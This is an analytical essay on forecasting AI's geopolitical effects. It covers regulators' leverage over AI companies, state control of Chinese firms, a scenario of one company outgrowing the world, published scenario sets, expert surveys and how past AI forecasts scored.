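The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can investigate AI companies without their agreement. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

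Regulators can reach these firms with a subpoena, a legal order that a court can punish a company for ignoring. The FTC wants information and can probably get much of it. The companies want to avoid the expense and keep control of their products. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any findings, so the outcome is still undecided.

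The investigation could also help enforce the accord. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and it has long treated a company's broken privacy promises to consumers as deception. If a company publicly promises an independent audit and then holds a sham one, the FTC might be able to argue that this is deception too. But officials can't learn how a model behaves from documents and testimony alone. They also need people who can test it, and the companies employ many of those people.

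### How closely the party directs Chinese companies

Segal sees "little question" that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology firms, although their interests sometimes differ from the state's. The party sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. Its policy of military-civil fusion speeds up the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Segal counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages, but he gives no example of a company obeying a party order.

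The best-known example of a state exerting power over a large technology company concerns Alibaba, which Bremmer named among the rivals to states, according to World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped the stock market listing of its sister company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time. The next spring regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Bremmer's article still presented Alibaba as a geopolitical power a year after Ma's speech.

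Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to follow rules on what content it may produce, and many have to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. A state-linked body owns 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the country's intelligence work. No Chinese company could expect to beat the army in open court the way Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California.

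All this is strong evidence that the party can stop a company from doing something, but the evidence that it can get a company to produce what the party wants is weaker. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The company seems to have been willing to comply, but the chips were not good enough.

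Political pressure also hurts the party. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with private entrepreneurs, which many people took as a sign that the government needed entrepreneurs to invest again. The United States has a similar problem. The Pentagon could stop its staff from using Claude, but it could not make Anthropic supply the version the Pentagon wanted.

The lack of public quarrels between Chinese companies and the party is also hard to interpret. The companies may agree with the party, or they may bargain with it in private, where outsiders cannot see what they refuse. A forecaster can reasonably assume that Chinese models are available to the Chinese state, and can be more confident of this than of the US government's access to American models. But this does not mean that the Chinese state could order a breakthrough.

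### A company without rivals

Under the formula for refusals, a company has much more power if n is one. In an appendix to his Forethought essay on whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson asks whether a single company could do so. He thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its own research before anyone else and make very rapid progress for a while. It could then use that lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, because investors would prefer it to its rivals or because its better software would earn more from each chip. Davidson also mentions lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging competitors. While the monopoly lasted, the company would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government too dependent on its services to interfere.

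A company in this position might keep its best model to itself. Selling access brings in money but lets rivals train their own models on the model's output. Suppose the company uses 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers and 40 per cent for research. If it stopped selling and moved all its chips to research, it would have 2.5 times as much computing for research. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing, research would go about 1.6 times as fast. Losing all its revenue for that gain is a poor bargain unless investors are very patient. Selling older models while using the best one internally looks much more attractive, and AI companies already do this for months at a time.

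This is harder for a government to handle than an open refusal. The Pentagon knew what Claude could do and what Anthropic would not allow. Officials cannot demand a model they have never heard of, and a subpoena for documents on past incidents may not reveal it. Segal warns that governments may be unprepared for sudden jumps in what models can do. Private use makes being caught unprepared more likely.

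Even a complete monopoly on AI would not be enough, because producing most of the world's output also takes factories, machines and robots. This is the second step in Davidson's argument. He puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy even at $1 trillion a year. The company would therefore need capital that builds more capital. If it starts with $1 trillion and its stock doubles every D months, it reaches $400 trillion after

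D × log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 × D

months. Davidson supposes that the company has nine months before a rival catches up, so its factories and robots would have to double about once a month. If they doubled every three months, it would need more than two years. At one doubling a year, which is his own estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would need almost nine years. After nine months it would own about $1.7 trillion, or 0.4 per cent of what everybody else had.

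Davidson said he would bet against monthly doubling right after AGI. He later added that the better starting point is the end of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software, when the technology would be more advanced and faster doubling more plausible. A company also has an advantage over a country because it can stop its own staff from making deals that give the technology away, whereas a government would have to restrain many competing firms.

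The strongest objection is that governments would intervene, as Davidson accepts. A company with that much industry could turn it into military power, which gives the state an excellent reason to act early. But a government that relied on a single supplier could not do what the Pentagon did in 2026. Cutting the company off might stop the government's own ministries from working, and officials could delay the decision until it was too late.

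But the factories would be much harder to hide than a model. They would need land, electricity, ports and raw materials, and the company's right to these would depend on courts and police that it did not control. Even if its capital doubled every month, the company would own only $16 trillion after four months, about 4 per cent of the rest of the world's capital stock, and all of it would be within reach of some government's police.

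## Scenarios, expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold, such as Davidson's story of a company whose factories double every month. A scenario can be good without being likely, and Davidson himself would bet against the monthly doubling. A conditional forecast gives the probability of Y if X happens, for example a 30 per cent chance that a country with a two-year lead in AI wins some trade concession. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of Y by some date, without assuming X.

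Readers can check whether the parts of a scenario fit together and, later, whether its assumptions came true. They learn little if the scenario as a whole doesn't happen, because detailed scenarios almost never do. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent.

An unconditional forecast can be scored once its date has passed. The usual method is the Brier score,

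(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 90 per cent to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A single score reveals little, but over many forecasts an observer can see whether the events that someone called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time.

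A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Sytsma's simulations are also conditional, because their results hold only if feedbacks in the real economy fall within the ranges Sytsma chose.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, describe eight futures for a world with AGI, which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tried them out in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The scenarios differ in how many actors are at the front of AGI development and in who ends up with more power:

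| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact, including some they thought improbable, and wrote that they are "not meant to be predictions". The United States gains from AGI in two of the eight, but that doesn't mean its chance of gaining is one in four.

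The method comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for finding the assumptions a plan depends on and the signs that one of them is failing. The coalition scenario, for example, assumes that the United States keeps its technical lead, that allies help it restrict chips, and that developers can make AGI reliable. It also assumes that this lead brings a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is unclear, because a fast follower might get the same benefits.

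Working backwards from an outcome is sensible for planning but cannot show which outcome is likely. Pavel and colleagues also assume from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative. This excludes a future in which AGI arrives and the balance of power hardly changes, which is roughly what people who expect old limits to remain predict.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, had earlier described four scenarios in which American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium led AI development. It reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Three years later, that forecast is hard to judge because the paper gave no date and did not define a major advance. DeepSeek's R1 could count as one, or as a clever refinement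 of American methods. The paper also said that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear technology, but by 2025 the RAND team was treating export controls on chips as an important influence on how many actors could build AGI.

### Nine yes-or-no questions, or three

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each. The centre began with 25 factors, kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the resulting stories with comments from about 20 experts. They considered attaching probabilities but decided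 against it.

The Centre for Future Generations relied heavily on judgement when deciding which combinations to discard. It ruled out a state-backed race between the United States and China unless AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations, even though governments can start a race out of fear, as the missile gap showed. The centre also left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody does serious harm with it. Its reason was that harmful uses are more important for policymakers to plan for, not that it thought the harmless futures improbable.

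The most important omission for a forecast of power is decisive strategic advantage, which the centre defined as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence. It was among the original 25 factors, but the centre dropped it because it considered it a consequence of other factors, reasoning that superintelligence would probably bring it about. Fearon and others dispute that superintelligence would probably have this effect.

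One of the five scenarios, Plateau, can already be checked in part. In it, progress stalls by late 2026 for lack of good data, and investors refuse to pay for ever-larger training runs. Neither happened. The scenario was more accurate on adoption, with coding agents routine in software teams by mid-2026 and deeper changes to business taking years. Planners now have good reason to give Plateau less attention, although it isn't a failed forecast, because it had no probability attached.

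In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, set out eight possible worlds. The essay, reproduced on the site Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), combines two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off with uneven abilities, whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

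Unlike the RAND team, Sullivan and Feldman vary the conditions and don't specify who wins, which makes their scenarios more useful for testing a policy. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing (their World One), they would tighten chip controls as far as enforcement allows. If AI progress levels off and copying is easy, the same controls would be less useful and might slow the spread of American systems abroad. People who disagree about export controls may therefore be disagreeing about how easily China can copy.

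They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, watch for signals and update the odds. Suppose an official gives superintelligence a probability of 0.5, hard copying 0.5 and a racing China 0.6. If these are independent, World One, which combines all three, has a probability of 0.15. Suppose a Chinese laboratory then matches a new American model within three months, which the official thinks is three times as likely if copying is easy. The odds on hard copying fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and the probability of World One halves to 0.075. In practice the three are not independent, because Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be.

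All three of their questions concern the contest between the United States and China, so none of their scenarios is devoted to a company that defies its own government. The Centre for Future Generations covers that case in an ending called Silicon Blackmail.

These sets have similar themes, but this is weak evidence that the themes are right, because the forecasters have worked with one another. RAND and the Centre for Future Generations jointly published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and a RAND researcher commented on the centre's scenarios. Davidson and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts appear in earlier sections, also advised the centre.

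### A company's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which the two countries are about level. In the first, the US government has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training on the output of American models. In the second, it has done neither. Anthropic recommends both measures, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

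Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the company supports it with evidence, including an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Anthropic describes only the two scenarios in which its advice proves right. It omits the two in which China catches up despite tighter controls or stays behind without them. To judge the policy, a government would need the probability of a long lead with the controls and without them, and Anthropic gives neither probability.

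Anthropic says that a government with a new military AI capability can deploy it "in weeks, not years". But the Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Anthropic's model with models from Anthropic's competitors, finishing five months after the claim.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and people from a network of partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report the 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents moved a slider between a world in which two or three actors can build frontier AI in 2035 and one in which dozens can. Forty-six per cent answered on the concentrated side and 54 per cent on the dispersed side. Only 10 per cent answered near the middle, so an average would represent few respondents' views.

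They agreed much more about governance. Over 80 per cent expected little coherence between countries' AI rules. Nearly 70 per cent expected frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors, though not necessarily to become stronger than states.

Of the respondents who gave these details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those 65 or older. If half as many people in the oldest group had answered, with the same mix of opinions, the overall split would have been about even. Brandt and Segal say that the results reflect the expectations of experts, not those of the wider population.

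The question also doesn't specify whether concentration refers to companies or countries. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only organisations that could build frontier models in 2035, the frontier would be shared by three companies, all in one country. A respondent might call this concentrated because there are so few companies or because they are all in the same country. Even a perfect forecast of who can build the models would cover only the first step from capability to control.

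### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. The forecasts included his own and those of superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
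| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
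| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He thinks events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

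Six misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear, because the errors aren't independent. Better models raise both test scores and revenue, so anyone who misjudged the general pace would miss on most of these measures. Forecasts for a single year were also better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7, but the median on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

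AI progress in mathematics came sooner than almost all forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median expert forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which scores a much worse 0.86. Because his deadline was earlier, his score reflects an error in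 timing that the panel's score could miss.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by an investor, also grades its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. This practice is admirable, but a hit rate of 48 per cent means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

### Surprising models, ordinary politics

People who underestimated the models did not necessarily underestimate their political effects. On the economy, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, considers the prediction that AI would improve very fast clearly correct, but he is still waiting to see whether it will transform the world.

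A forecast of a political effect combines the probability of the capability with the probability of the effect given the capability. When a capability arrives early, the first of these rises to 1. The second has to be judged separately, and it may fall if the capability is in use and nothing follows. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between fast conversion, in which a visible effect has a 60 per cent chance of appearing within a year, and slow conversion, in which it has a 10 per cent chance. After a year without one, the probability of fast conversion falls from 50 to

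0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

or 31 per cent. The forecaster should then expect the effect later than before, even though the models were better than expected.

This reasoning has a limit, because forecasters underestimated more than test scores. Customers paid for these systems faster than superforecasters predicted, so forecasters also underestimated at least the early part of adoption. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1 per cent of world output, and it could double several times before the effect was noticeable in GDP. One government's ability to make another obey is even further removed from revenue than GDP is, and no benchmark or sales figure measures it.

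### How well experts see 25 years ahead

A 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts struggled to predict politics better than well-informed people from other fields, and that everyone's accuracy fell the further ahead they predicted. Many readers summarised the study as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

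Their newer paper scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion and, in 1997 only, how likely various borders were to change. On the nuclear questions, specialists on nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors grew 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones as forecasts looked further ahead.

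Specialists can track a nuclear programme because it needs reactors, enriched uranium and years of work. They have less to follow when predicting border changes, which may happen because a government collapses or a neighbour decides to invade. If the same contrast holds for AI, experts should be better at predicting which countries will have a capability than what those countries will make others do. That is consistent with the case for basing limits on capabilities, but the evidence is thin, covering only two topics and a few dozen forecasters. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero.

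Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes faster, so a 25-year forecast of its political effects should probably be less reliable than the forecasts they studied.

Their paper also deals with a mistake that matters for any long forecast, which is misjudging how risk accumulates. If an event has the same probability f each year, independently of other years, its probability over T years is

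1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 40 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Someone who calls an AI-enabled attack "very unlikely" in any given year may therefore be accepting a considerable risk over a generation.

Few forecasts about AI's geopolitical effects have been scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that studied old long-range forecasts, explains that such records are rare because many forecasts were too vague to score, and the data needed to check them are sometimes secret or no longer collected. Newer projects are trying to avoid these problems. The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe will run monthly until 2028, with geopolitics among its themes, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans. One round, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about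 democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies and about when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks a crowd which countries will lead in AI research and chips. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes an earlier attempt, in which CSET wrote three scenarios about AI and US-China tensions and used a forecasting crowd to look five years ahead.

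### Three questions that could be scored

A good question has a date and a rule that lets two people who disagree about AI agree on the answer. These three test different links in the chain from capability to control:

1. Will an independent assessor with access to a frontier company's internal models report, by 31 December 2027, that AI makes the company's AI research at least three times as fast as it would be without AI? The answer is yes if the assessor's published central estimate is 3 or more. It is no if every such estimate is lower, and the question is void if nobody publishes one.
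2. Will output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector be at least 12 per cent higher in 2029 than in 2026? The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first annual figure for 2029 decides it.
3. Suppose that on 31 December 2028 the best Chinese model scores no higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than an American model released at least 12 months earlier. Will China, by 31 December 2032, have been bound for at least two years by a published agreement that limits its AI training and places no comparable limit on the United States? The text of the agreement decides it. The question is void if the condition fails or Epoch has stopped publishing the index.

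The first question concerns whether a capable model has a usable application, in this case AI research. Its threshold comes from the Centre for Future Generations. METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic comes close to the kind of assessment required to answer it, although METR compared the company's progress with its progress a year earlier.

The second tests whether adoption brings greater resources. Productivity would rise by about 6 per cent in three years if it grew at its average rate since the Second World War. A rise of 12 per cent would be remarkable, though economists would still have to determine how much of it came from AI.

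The third question is about superiority and control, and it is conditional because a long American lead may never appear. People who expect such a lead to be decisive should give "yes" a much higher probability than people who expect China to refuse, retaliate or catch up. A "no" would not rule out other kinds of control. Forecasters would also need to answer the same question for a world in which China keeps pace. The difference between the two probabilities, much like Dahl's M, would be a rough estimate of the lead's effect, because whatever caused China to fall behind might also have made it more willing to sign. Publishing a forecast could also change the result, if it frightened Beijing into attacking the American programme first.
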